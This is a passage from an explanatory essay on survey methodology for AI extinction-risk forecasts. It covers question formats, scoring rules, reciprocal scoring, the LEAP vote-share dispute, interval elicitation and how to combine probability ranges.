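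As with the college graduates, several things differed at once. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job first may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. Grace and colleagues also suggest that some people may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to, or may have counted physical work as part of occupations but not tasks.

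An experiment could test these explanations one at a time, for example by asking some people about all occupations without first showing them the list of jobs. People will also be able to check which format's forecasts came closer, which no one could do after human extinction.

### When could AI have experiences?

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a survey from May 2024 in which 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults estimated when an AI system would have subjective experience, such as seeing or feeling pain. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the dates at which the curves reached 50%. These dates did not differ significantly between questions that fixed the years and questions that fixed the probabilities (p = 0.88), though this may not mean that the choice of format doesn't matter.

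The researchers' median answers agree less well at the far end of the curve.

| Fixed year | Median probability | Fixed probability | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 10% | 2030 |
| 2034 | 25% | 50% | 2050 |
| 2100 | 70% | 90% | 2100 |

The two formats roughly match for the next decade, but one gives 70% by 2100 and the other gives 90%. Members of the public gave a probability of 60% by 2100 when asked how likely the outcome was by fixed years. When asked when it would reach fixed probabilities, they put the chance at 90% by 2075.

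The fixed-probability version didn't let people answer "never", which probably explains much of this. Somebody who thinks there is a 25% chance that no AI will ever have experiences can't honestly name a year by which the chance that one does reaches 90%, because that chance never rises above 75%. The median respondent from the public gave "never" 25%, and the median researcher gave it 10%. Many people must therefore have entered a date they didn't believe in. ESPAI's format was better, because people could write "never" in the blank, which the team counted as 100 million years.

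The survey is decent evidence that the two formats can give similar results for the middle of a forecast, at least for this question. It doesn't explain why ESPAI found a 17-year gap and this team found none. The two surveys asked about different milestones, and the comparison of experience forecasts also included the general public.

### Seven boxes at Harvard

Another format offers a list of ranges instead of a blank, which might help explain why the Harvard audience's answers were so much higher than ESPAI's. Audience members chose one of seven ranges. The lowest was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)", the next was 5–20%, and the middle one was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the answers of the 89 people who responded both before and after the event.

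We can calculate how much of the gap the ranges could produce. The study counts every answer as the midpoint of its range, so "under 5%" becomes 2.5% and "5–20%" becomes 12.5%. If the ten researchers from the earlier example had used this form, their median would have risen from 5% to 12.5%, and their mean from 16.2% to about 17.8%, still far below the Harvard audience's mean of 50.5%.

The list could also have influenced which range people chose. Five of the seven options cover probabilities above 20%, and a person without a firm opinion may assume that the middle of a list is a normal answer. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the question was about what would happen if AI companies proceeded "largely unimpeded". Either of these could easily have had a larger effect than the list.

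The ranges are particularly bad at recording small risks. Someone who thinks the chance is 4% and someone who thinks it is 1 in 30 million both have to choose "under 5%", and the study counts both as 2.5%, which is 750,000 times the second person's estimate.

The format is less of a problem for the study's main purpose, which was to see whether the event changed people's answers. After about an hour of talk, debate and questions, the median moved up to the 60–80% range and the mean rose to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 chose a higher range. The form was the same both times, so it can't have caused the increase by itself, though some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The other 54 chose the same range again, but their opinions may have shifted within it.

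### What a stable median can show

AI Impacts describes the median of at least 5% as robust because four different questions produced it. The median is robust to changes in wording, but all four questions asked for percentages, so their agreement can't show how researchers would answer in another format. If researchers tend to write "5%" for any risk that seems small but serious, they will do so for each version of the question.

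The median has also been steady over time. ESPAI's question about extremely bad outcomes had a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two surveys, researchers came to expect human-level AI 13 years sooner, yet the median stayed at 5% both for extinction from "future AI advances" and for extremely bad outcomes. Researchers may have had no reason to think AI would be more dangerous if it arrived sooner, or their opinions may have shifted too little to reach the next round number.

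Comparisons within one format are therefore safer than the figures themselves. The tournament's experts were more worried about AI than its superforecasters, and researchers in 2023 expected advanced AI sooner than researchers in 2022. Both conclusions could hold even if every percentage were far too high, as long as the format affected the groups being compared in much the same way. A claim such as "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance of extinction", however, holds only if people give roughly the same answer when they can't use a percentage.

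The college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of 750,000 between the two question formats, and no one has run the same test on AI researchers. Grace and colleagues think expertise and quantitative training might protect their respondents from such a large effect. They could find out by giving a random half of the next survey's respondents a "1 in X" blank to fill in, with no examples beside it.

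## Whether honest answers about extinction can be rewarded

AI Impacts paid researchers to take part in ESPAI, but it had no way to pay more for a careful, sincere answer about extinction than for a careless one. Forecasting tournaments do this for ordinary events with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting their actual credence.

### How a scoring rule makes honesty pay

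The best-known proper scoring rule is the quadratic score, or Brier score. Someone reports a probability *r* for an event, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is (*x* − *r*)², so it is largest for confident mistakes. Suppose an organiser pays the person $100 × (1 − penalty).

A researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that Congress will pass the AI testing law by the end of 2028. The table shows what she can expect from different reports.

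| She reports | Payment if the law passes | Payment if it doesn't | Average, given her 10% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $100.00 | $90.00 |
| 5% | $9.75 | $99.75 | $90.75 |
| 10% | $19.00 | $99.00 | $91.00 |
| 20% | $36.00 | $96.00 | $90.00 |
| 50% | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 |

She does best by reporting 10%. In general, a person with credence *p* who reports *r* expects a penalty of

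*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *p*.

Some reasonable-looking formulas don't have this property. If the penalty were just the distance between *r* and *x*, she would expect $82 for reporting 10% and $90 for reporting 0%, so she should claim to be certain that the law will fail.

The Brier score gives people very little reason to be careful with small probabilities. Someone who believes 0.1% but reports 1% expects to lose $100 × 0.009², or less than a cent. Reporting 11% instead of 10% costs slightly more, although it is proportionally a much smaller exaggeration. Even a person who believed 1 in 15 million and reported 5%, the college graduates' two median answers for extinction, would expect to lose only 25 cents. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a person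 gave to what happened, is stricter. Under that score, the expected penalty for reporting 1% instead of 0.1% is about 13 times the penalty for reporting 11% instead of 10%.

### Why the rule can't be applied to extinction

Like a winning bet, a prize for accuracy is worthless after human extinction. A researcher should therefore care only about what she is paid if humanity survives, which is $100 × (1 − *r*²), where *r* is the probability of extinction she reports. This payment is highest when she reports 0%, whether she thinks the chance of extinction is 1% or 99%. Every other proper scoring rule has the same problem, because it pays the most for a report of 0% when the event doesn't happen.

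Even if prizes kept their value after extinction, someone asked about extinction by 2100 would have to wait more than 70 years for the money. ESPAI's main question has no deadline, so survival could never settle it. Bets paid in advance, like Caplan's, avoid worthless prizes but are too imprecise to measure small credences.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, as well as on ordinary accuracy. Those judgments are available now, so the organiser can pay people without waiting to see whether their forecasts about extinction were right.

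### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes how such rewards would work. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Everyone predicts the other team's median forecast, and those who come closest earn the most.

This doesn't obviously reward the truth. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If each expects the others to answer 0, each does best by answering 0 too.

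Karger and colleagues rule this out by further assuming that Anna always does the serious modelling and that the others know at least one person will. They also assume that the prize is big enough to justify the effort, and that anyone who makes the effort expects others who do so to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the work if they want to win. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

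The assumption that careful people expect to agree looks false for extinction. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely after months of discussion. ESPAI's median of 5% is also an easier Schelling point, because anyone who follows the subject knows it and can report it without doing any work.

Suppose a researcher's credence is 20%, but she expects the other team's median to be 5%. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 5%. Karger and colleagues also consider people who value the truth for its own sake. Let α be how much she cares about being close to the truth and π how much she cares about being close to the others. With quadratic penalties for both, her best report is

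(α × 20% + π × 5%) / (α + π).

She reports 12.5% if she cares equally about both, and 6.5% if the prize matters nine times as much to her. This conflict doesn't arise in the paper's model, because each person has only their own unbiased evidence and so expects the others' average to match their own estimate. A researcher who has read the published surveys also has evidence of what the others think, so she can expect their average to differ from her own estimate.

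Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may misreport their beliefs if they expect their peers to be biased. They suggest choosing forecasters with good records, so that nobody has reason to expect bias. That is harder for extinction, where no one has a record. Private information causes a similar problem, since a researcher who has seen alarming unpublished results has an incentive to ignore them if the other team hasn't seen them. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But all 50 could easily miss results that a company keeps secret. Karger and colleagues also warn about laziness and about friends on opposite teams agreeing on their answers in advance.

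### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers would soon be known, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of COVID-19 cases in India on 30 June. After exclusions, there were 1,284 participants, randomly assigned to three groups. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes would each win $100. In another, the same prizes would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the prizes would go to people drawn at random.

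The team measured errors on a scale where lower is better and the control group's average is 0. The median was −0.53 for people rewarded for matching reality, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) and −0.34 for the control group. Both rewarded groups did better than the control group and were statistically indistinguishable from each other. On another measure, which included each person's uncertainty about the answer, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching reality.

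This is good evidence that predicting a trusted panel can make people try harder. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, which gave everybody a reason to expect accurate answers from them. A panel estimating extinction risk would have no such incentive. The participants also had historical data for every question.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how various US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams largely agreed about which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The forecasters' median estimate for total US deaths in 2021 if none of the policies were adopted was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

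Of the 19 forecasters who answered an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at only 15%. We should expect larger differences for extinction, because someone with a credence of 20% may know that most of the panel's estimates are far lower.

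Other methods make it easier to report a minority opinion honestly. In choice-matching, which Karger and colleagues also describe, people choose an answer and then predict how everyone else will answer. Their score depends partly on the predictions of others who chose the same answer, so a pessimist doesn't have to pretend to agree with the majority. The proof that honesty is the best strategy still assumes that everyone starts with the same expectations about how many people hold each view.

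### A vote share reported as a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute used a related idea in a survey about AI progress, but its report misdescribed the result. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, introduced LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly surveys. Ezra Karger and Arvind Narayanan, the critic of extinction probabilities, also co-wrote the report.

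One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. The survey asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, respondents predicted that 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress, but the report said the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match that scenario. It also described the 28% average for slow progress as a chance. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* likewise reported the answer for rapid progress as the chance experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline.

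A predicted share of votes doesn't tell us how likely the person thinks rapid progress is. Let *p* be their credence in rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share they expect to choose it if it doesn't. The share they expect overall is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Three people with very different credences can all expect 23%:

| Credence in rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
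|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 23% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 50% | 40% | 6% | 23% |

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared the mistake to misreading an election forecast. A model that predicts Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote may put his chance of winning much higher than 55%.

Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The experts will almost all agree, so Bouchard argued that someone who considers an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%, and someone who considers it 49% likely should answer 0%. That would be correct if the penalty were the distance between the prediction and the result. LEAP squares that distance, so the best answers are 51% and 49%. The predicted share therefore equals the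 probability in this case, provided respondents know the scoring formula and work out what it implies. AI progress is less clear-cut than an eruption, and panelists may well disagree about which scenario came closest.

The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* how far the answers can diverge. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Under a squared penalty, her best prediction of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If LEAP scored by distance, her best prediction would be 20%, which also differs from her credence of 23%.

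The report's main text treated the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. According to a footnote, participants had given the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, which is also different from the share of panelists who would choose it. As titotal points out, respondents probably confused these questions too, since the scenarios and instructions filled three and a half pages. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took the survey, said he had confused them. If many others did the same, the published 23% may be closer to an average credence than the question's wording implies. But nobody knows how many did, so the figure is hard to interpret.

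### The authors' defence and the correction

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question in the comments under Bouchard's post. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can reward accurate predictions. Murphy also initially defended calling the answers probabilities, citing the work on reciprocal scoring, but agreed to specify that they were about which scenario would match *best*.

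Karger gave titotal another reason to ask about the panel. Suppose a stubborn panelist, Bob, will say, whatever happens, that progress was rapid. His prediction of what his colleagues will say may still be useful, and the institute can check it. titotal replied that one number can't separate Bob's views on AI from his views on the panel. Bob might predict 50% because he thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or because he thinks his colleagues will choose at random. One commenter suggested that asking about other people can also encourage honesty when respondents are embarrassed by their own opinions.

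By 2 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Karger maintained that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. This seems fair, as the dispute concerned one question out of 18, though it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

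The simplest improvement, which titotal recommends, is to ask people directly for their probability of each scenario and add separate questions about the panel that the institute can score. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected people's own probabilities for the same three scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress 61.4%, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress, while LEAP's predicted vote share for slow progress was 28%. Different people answered at different times, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the wording.

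A question about votes can also ask for a probability. In spring 2026, LEAP members estimated the chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The experts' median was 80%. Such an estimate depends on what people expect from the panel as well as from AI.

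None of these votes could settle a question about extinction. A panel that meets in 2100 to say whether humanity has died out will always answer no, so forecasters do best by predicting a 0% chance of a yes vote, whatever they believe about the risk. Ordinary scoring can work for disasters that leave survivors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters thought that AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. Scores on such questions could eventually show who forecasts AI disasters well, but they wouldn't reward anyone for being honest about extinction.

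### Whether the slow scenario was too fast

Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios, and it would apply even if LEAP had asked for probabilities. In the slowest scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought this was already very fast progress and worried that calling it "slow" would anchor people to expect more from AI. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

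Murphy replied that anyone expecting less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Choosing the best match gives everyone an option, but it doesn't remove the possible anchor. The 28% predicted for "slow" therefore covers both the scenario as written and a complete halt in AI progress.

For software, the slow scenario looks much less ambitious than it did in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 the research group METR reported an 80% success rate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on tasks that take human experts about three hours. That doesn't show whether the label influenced people's answers in 2025. To find out, the institute could give a random half of the panel a slowest scenario in which AI hardly improves, and compare the two halves' predictions.

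## What ranges add to survey results

ESPAI's main extinction question has a blank for only one number, so we can't tell how many researchers would have given a range. Only one of the 44 people who answered Bensinger's survey wrote ranges. But people who type a single number may not have an exact one in mind. Three economists checked for this by asking older Americans about dementia.

### Asking again about the same number

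For *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2022), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari added questions to the 2016 round of a large US survey of people over 50. They analyzed answers from 1,255 people without dementia, who estimated the "percent chance" that they would develop it one day. Like AI researchers asked about extinction, these people had little to base a number on, because doctors have no tool for predicting an individual's risk of dementia.

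Everyone first answered on the usual scale from 0 to 100. The interviewer then asked whether the number was exact or the person had been rounding or approximating. Those who had been rounding could then give an exact number or a range. People who insisted they didn't know could also give a range if they said this was because they were uncertain about the chances.

| Final answer | Share of people |
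|---|---|
| The first number, which they called exact | 34.8% |
| A rounded number, then an unrounded one | 14.3% |
| A range | 46.5% |
| Could not be classified | 4.4% |

Nearly half of these people eventually gave a range, though only 6.5% had volunteered one as their first answer. More educated people were more likely to give ranges, so we can't attribute the ranges to difficulty with percentages. Many AI researchers would probably also give a range if a survey offered the option, though the share could be very different for questions about extinction.

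The economists also found good evidence that ranges reflect uncertainty. When they asked some of the same people how likely they were to buy long-term care insurance, 42% gave a range. Only 25% did when told to assume they would never develop dementia, and 17% when told to assume they would. People gave fewer ranges when they no longer had to guess about something important, which is another reason to ask about extinction separately for easy and hard AI alignment.

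The widths of the ranges are harder to trust, because some people may have copied the interviewers' examples. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and about one in ten was 80 points or wider. The interviewers had offered three examples, "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent", which are 20, 10 and 20 points wide. People who volunteered a range gave ones with the same median width, but they had probably already heard the examples after an earlier question about long-term care.

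### How the first number relates to the range

A person's first number is not much help in predicting how wide their range will be. The median width was 20 points whether people had started with 0%, 50% or something else. People who said 50% were no more likely to give a range than those who picked another number above 0%, although some psychologists have suggested that "50%" often means "I have no idea". People who said 0% were different, because 73% of them called their answer exact.

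The first number people give is also a poor guide to where their range will be. Of the 442 people who gave a number and then a range, 11% started with the exact midpoint of the range and 58% with another number inside it. The other 31% started with a number outside their range, and about half of those numbers were more than ten points away from it. When people volunteered a range first and the interviewer then pressed them for one number, over 90% chose a number inside the range.

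Giustinelli and colleagues treat the later answer as the person's real belief and the first as a quick, error-prone version of it. They accept that they can't observe what people were thinking, and that a second question may prompt people to change their minds. Some people may also have had no settled belief before the interviewer asked. In any of these cases, a researcher's first answer to the ESPAI question may differ from the one they would give two minutes later.

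Among people thinking about their own health, those who settled on a very small probability had tended to start with a larger one. If AI researchers do the same, some answers of 5% would fall after a follow-up question, but this is a guess.

Rounding by itself is probably a smaller problem for estimates of extinction risk than for estimates of dementia risk. In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, the same economists report that answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10, but about half of respondents give finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle. An answer of 5% could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5% if the respondent uses only multiples of 5, but only 4.5% to 5.5% if they use every whole number near zero. ESPAI could find out which applies by adding the economists' first follow-up question, "exact or rounded?"

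### Ranges that someone can check

Psychologists have long tested people's ranges for quantities with known values, such as the population of Spain. If someone gives 80% intervals for 100 such quantities, about 80 should contain the right answer, but usually far fewer do. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, note that 90% intervals can contain the truth as little as half the time.

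The format of the question makes a large difference to how often a range contains the truth. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman showed this in 2004, in experiments that *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes. They asked some people for an 80% interval in one go and others for its two ends separately, for example first a value they were 90% sure was too low and then one they were 90% sure was too high. The two questions are logically equivalent, since both leave a 10% chance on each side, but the intervals given in one go contained the truth 39% of the time and those built from separate ends 57% of the time, according to *The case for overconfidence is overstated*. Soll and Klayman's explanation is that people who think about each end separately search their memory twice and find more reasons to be unsure. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the improvement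 as slight, and even the better format fell well short of 80%.

People may not mean "90% sure" literally. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Karl Teigen and Magne Jørgensen in which people gave 90% intervals and then estimated that only about half of those intervals would contain the truth. The essay with Mandelkern suggests that people narrow their intervals to say something useful. For example, saying that Mozart was born between 1400 and 1900 is certainly right but not very informative.

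Letting people choose their own interval and then asking how sure they are of it may reduce overconfidence. Winman, Hansson and Juslin tested something similar in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004). Overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely a given interval was to contain the answer instead of producing an interval themselves.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) describes a four-step question. An expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then says how confident they are that the truth lies between the limits. In the older three-step version, the interviewer sets the confidence level in advance, for example at 80%.

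To compare experts who chose different levels of confidence, we have to convert their intervals to the same level. Suppose an ecologist's best guess for a population is 100 snails, and the ecologist is 60% confident that the true number is between 70 and 160. A simple conversion to 80% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives an interval of 60 to 180.

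Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested their question on two groups of health experts, of 21 and 24 people, and on 34 ecologists and biologists. Across the three studies, the experts' 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a large improvement on earlier research by other teams. In the two studies that compared the formats directly, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more than the three-step one. With so few experts, that advantage could plausibly be anywhere from negligible (0.04) to very large (1.18).

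### Why people don't widen their ranges enough

Soll, Palley and colleagues offer an explanation for narrow ranges that fits AI risk fairly well. They asked people questions such as how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia spends commuting, and had them divide 100% among several ranges of minutes. The participants' answers were about as spread out as the real commuting times, but should have been more spread out, because most people don't know how long commutes in Philadelphia usually take. Someone who can't say whether a typical commute takes 20 minutes or 40 has to allow for both possibilities as well as for the differences between workers. The participants knew they lacked this knowledge, but didn't know how to account for that in their answers.

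Jon Baron doubts that stretching everybody's ranges by a fixed amount afterwards can work. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), he writes that the problem is psychological and that "no mathematical method of fixing it will work consistently", though some ways of asking might help a lot. The adjustment needed also depends on the level of confidence. In a 2007 study, David Budescu and Ning Du found that people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals about right and their 50% intervals too wide.

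*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer program that gives people a series of choices, instead of asking them for estimates, and finds the range of values consistent with their answers. In four experiments, these ranges were much less overconfident than those from eight formats that asked for values directly. A similar program could ask people whether extinction is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from urns with different proportions of red balls, then report the range of probabilities consistent with each person's answers.

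Forecasters can also describe their uncertainty about a quantity in two fuller formats. In the probability format, they divide 100% among fixed ranges of values, as the people estimating commutes did. In the quantile format, they name the values they think the result has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared the two formats using forecasts from 1,147 people, who predicted quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate.

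People who were accurate in the first survey tended to be accurate again in the fifth, with a correlation of 0.58 in the quantile format and 0.26 without it. The quantile format is therefore better for finding skilled forecasters, though this doesn't show that its forecasts are more accurate. Some people misunderstood the format and gave values that went down when they should have gone up.

### Extinction is not a number between two limits

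These experiments don't show whether ranges for the probability of extinction are too narrow. We can check whether someone's range for the population of Spain contains the true number, but extinction either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome lies between 10% and 50%. Nobody could count how often ranges for extinction contain the truth, even if they could observe the outcome.

We could run a weaker check on forecasts of many separate events. If a forecaster gives a range of 10% to 50% for each of 100 events, roughly 10 to 50 of them should happen. If 80 happen, the ranges were probably wrong. But very wide ranges would pass this test easily, and we can't use it for extinction, which could happen only once.

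The same difficulty affects the 90% bounds that Kauk collected from language models, because no later event could show whether 90% was the right level. The simple conversion used for snails also fails, because it can produce a negative probability. If a researcher gives a best guess of 5% and a range of 1% to 20% with 50% confidence, stretching both sides to reach 90% confidence gives a range of −2.2% to 32%.

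Asking for the two ends of a range separately would still be sensible, since it makes people think about reasons for a high number and reasons for a low one. But if someone gives "1% to 20%" as the chance of extinction, we can only treat that range as a description of their opinion.

### Combining five ranges

Suppose five researchers give ranges for the probability of extinction.

| Researcher | Lower end | Upper end | Midpoint |
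|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Ben | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Chloe | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Dev | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Eva | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| **Median** | **5%** | **20%** | **12.5%** |

A headline might read "Researchers put the risk at 12.5%". Five people who all answered "12% to 13%" would produce the same headline, but here Ana's highest figure is a twentieth of Eva's lowest, so their ranges don't overlap.

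Reporting "5% to 20%" is better, but readers could easily misunderstand it. It looks like the uncertainty of a typical researcher, and in this group it happens to be Chloe's range. It doesn't mean that most of the group thinks the probability is between 5% and 20%, because Ana's range lies entirely outside it and Ben's only touches it.

If each of the five researchers had chosen a single number from their own range, the median of those numbers would have been at least 5% and at most 20%, which are the two medians we reported. The mean would have been between 7.2% and 31.2%. A survey that asks only for single numbers gives one figure within these limits, and readers can't see how different it could have been.

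The choice of midpoint also affects the results. One midpoint of a range from 5% to 20% is the arithmetic mean, 12.5%. Another is the geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which is 10% (twice 5% and half of 20%). Using the geometric mean lowers the median of the midpoints from 12.5% to 10%, and their mean from 19.2% to 14.9%.

The two midpoints differ most for small risks. Suppose Ana had written "between 1 in a million and 1%". The ordinary midpoint of her range is still about 0.5%, or 1 in 200, while the geometric one is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. If her lower end were exactly 0%, the geometric midpoint would also be 0%, even though she hadn't ruled out extinction. Ana gave neither midpoint herself, and the dementia survey suggests that when people give a single number, it is seldom the midpoint of their range.

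We can avoid midpoints by asking how many researchers put the risk at 10% or more. Dev and Eva certainly do, Ana and Ben certainly don't, and Chloe might, so the answer is two or three out of five. For a threshold of 15%, only Eva certainly counts, and Chloe and Dev might, so the answer is one to three. The number of researchers who can't be placed on either side is also useful, and single numbers would hide it.

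### Above or below a person's own limit

This kind of count can include one-sided answers. Hubinger's "more than 10%" has no useful midpoint, but it puts him above every threshold up to 10%. If Eva had said "at least 20%", the medians for the group would be the same.

A survey can also let respondents set their own threshold for acceptable risk. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 US national security practitioners, most of them current or former government officials. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe before 2050 that killed more than 10 million people, and how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Respondents answered both questions by choosing from a list of ranges.

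The best-known result is that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. That percentage is based only on the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, so it represents about 34 of the 111 people surveyed. Among people asked for a limit, 24% said they were too uncertain to give one. The other 55 people could fall on either side of their limits, so the share of the whole sample who put the risk at or above their limit could be anything from 31% to 80%. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, left the base of 56 out of its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), and described the result as the view of "a majority of national security experts".

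Of the 56 people, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 16% chose the same range for both and 39% chose a lower one. "At or above" includes the 16%, but their answers don't show whether they put the risk above their limit. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" twice might think the risk is 2% and accept up to 4%, or the other way round. The answers therefore show only that at least 45% put the risk above their limit, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in places that most experts did.

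The report also describes the limit inconsistently. The main text calls it the maximum risk that people would accept, but a chart calls it the level at which pursuing AI leadership would become unacceptable. A person who chose the same range for the present risk and the limit may find the present risk just tolerable under the first description, but probably doesn't under the second.

The press release misreports another figure, stating that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. In the report, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave to this, not the share who expected it, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.

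The survey also shows how hard it can be to collect ranges. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI arriving. These years should get later as the probability rises, but two people gave them in exactly the reverse order, and another 17 gave them in an order that made no sense. The team kept the middle year from those 17 and discarded their other two years, which expressed their uncertainty.

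### Deciding with a number or a range

Suppose again that extinction would cost 100 units, and that a government can remove the risk with a precaution that costs 15. It consults Chloe, whose range for the risk is 5% to 20%.

If she reports only her midpoint, the government can compare average costs. A 12.5% risk costs 12.5 units on average, which is less than the precaution's 15, so the government does nothing. This rule is simple and always gives an answer, but the government never learns how close the decision was. If 20% is the better estimate, doing nothing costs 5 units more on average than the precaution.

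If Chloe reports her range, the government could plan for the worst case, 20%. The expected loss is then 20 units, so it buys the precaution. This protects it if the high end is right, but if 5% is the better estimate, it has spent 10 units more than the expected loss. The rule also gives great influence to anyone with a wide range. The government would spend as much in response to a modest person who answers "0% to 80%" as it would for someone who is sure that the risk is 80%.

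Giustinelli and colleagues discuss another rule, minimax regret, in connection with insurance for long-term care. For each option, the government works out the most it could lose if that choice turned out to be wrong, then picks the option with the smallest such loss. Here it could lose up to 10 units by buying the precaution and up to 5 by not buying it, so it doesn't buy.

Let *a* and *b* be the ends of the range, and let *c* be the cost of the precaution as a percentage of the loss, somewhere between them. The largest possible regret is *c* − *a* for buying and *b* − *c* for not buying. Buying is better when *b* − *c* is larger than *c* − *a*, which means when

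(*a* + *b*)/2 > *c*.

This is the ordinary midpoint again, so a government that follows minimax regret needs only the midpoint of the range for a yes-or-no decision like this one. The number a person gives first is not a substitute. In the dementia survey, many people's first numbers were above the top of their own ranges, and an insurer who relied on those numbers would expect too many people to buy.

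The government may not need a special rule for other precautions. A precaution that costs 3 units is worth buying at every probability in Chloe's range, and one that costs 25 units is worth buying at none of them. The rules can lead to different decisions only for precautions that cost between 5 and 20 units. A government that knows only the 12.5% figure would buy one precaution for 3 units and another for 10, without learning that Chloe's doubts affect only the second.
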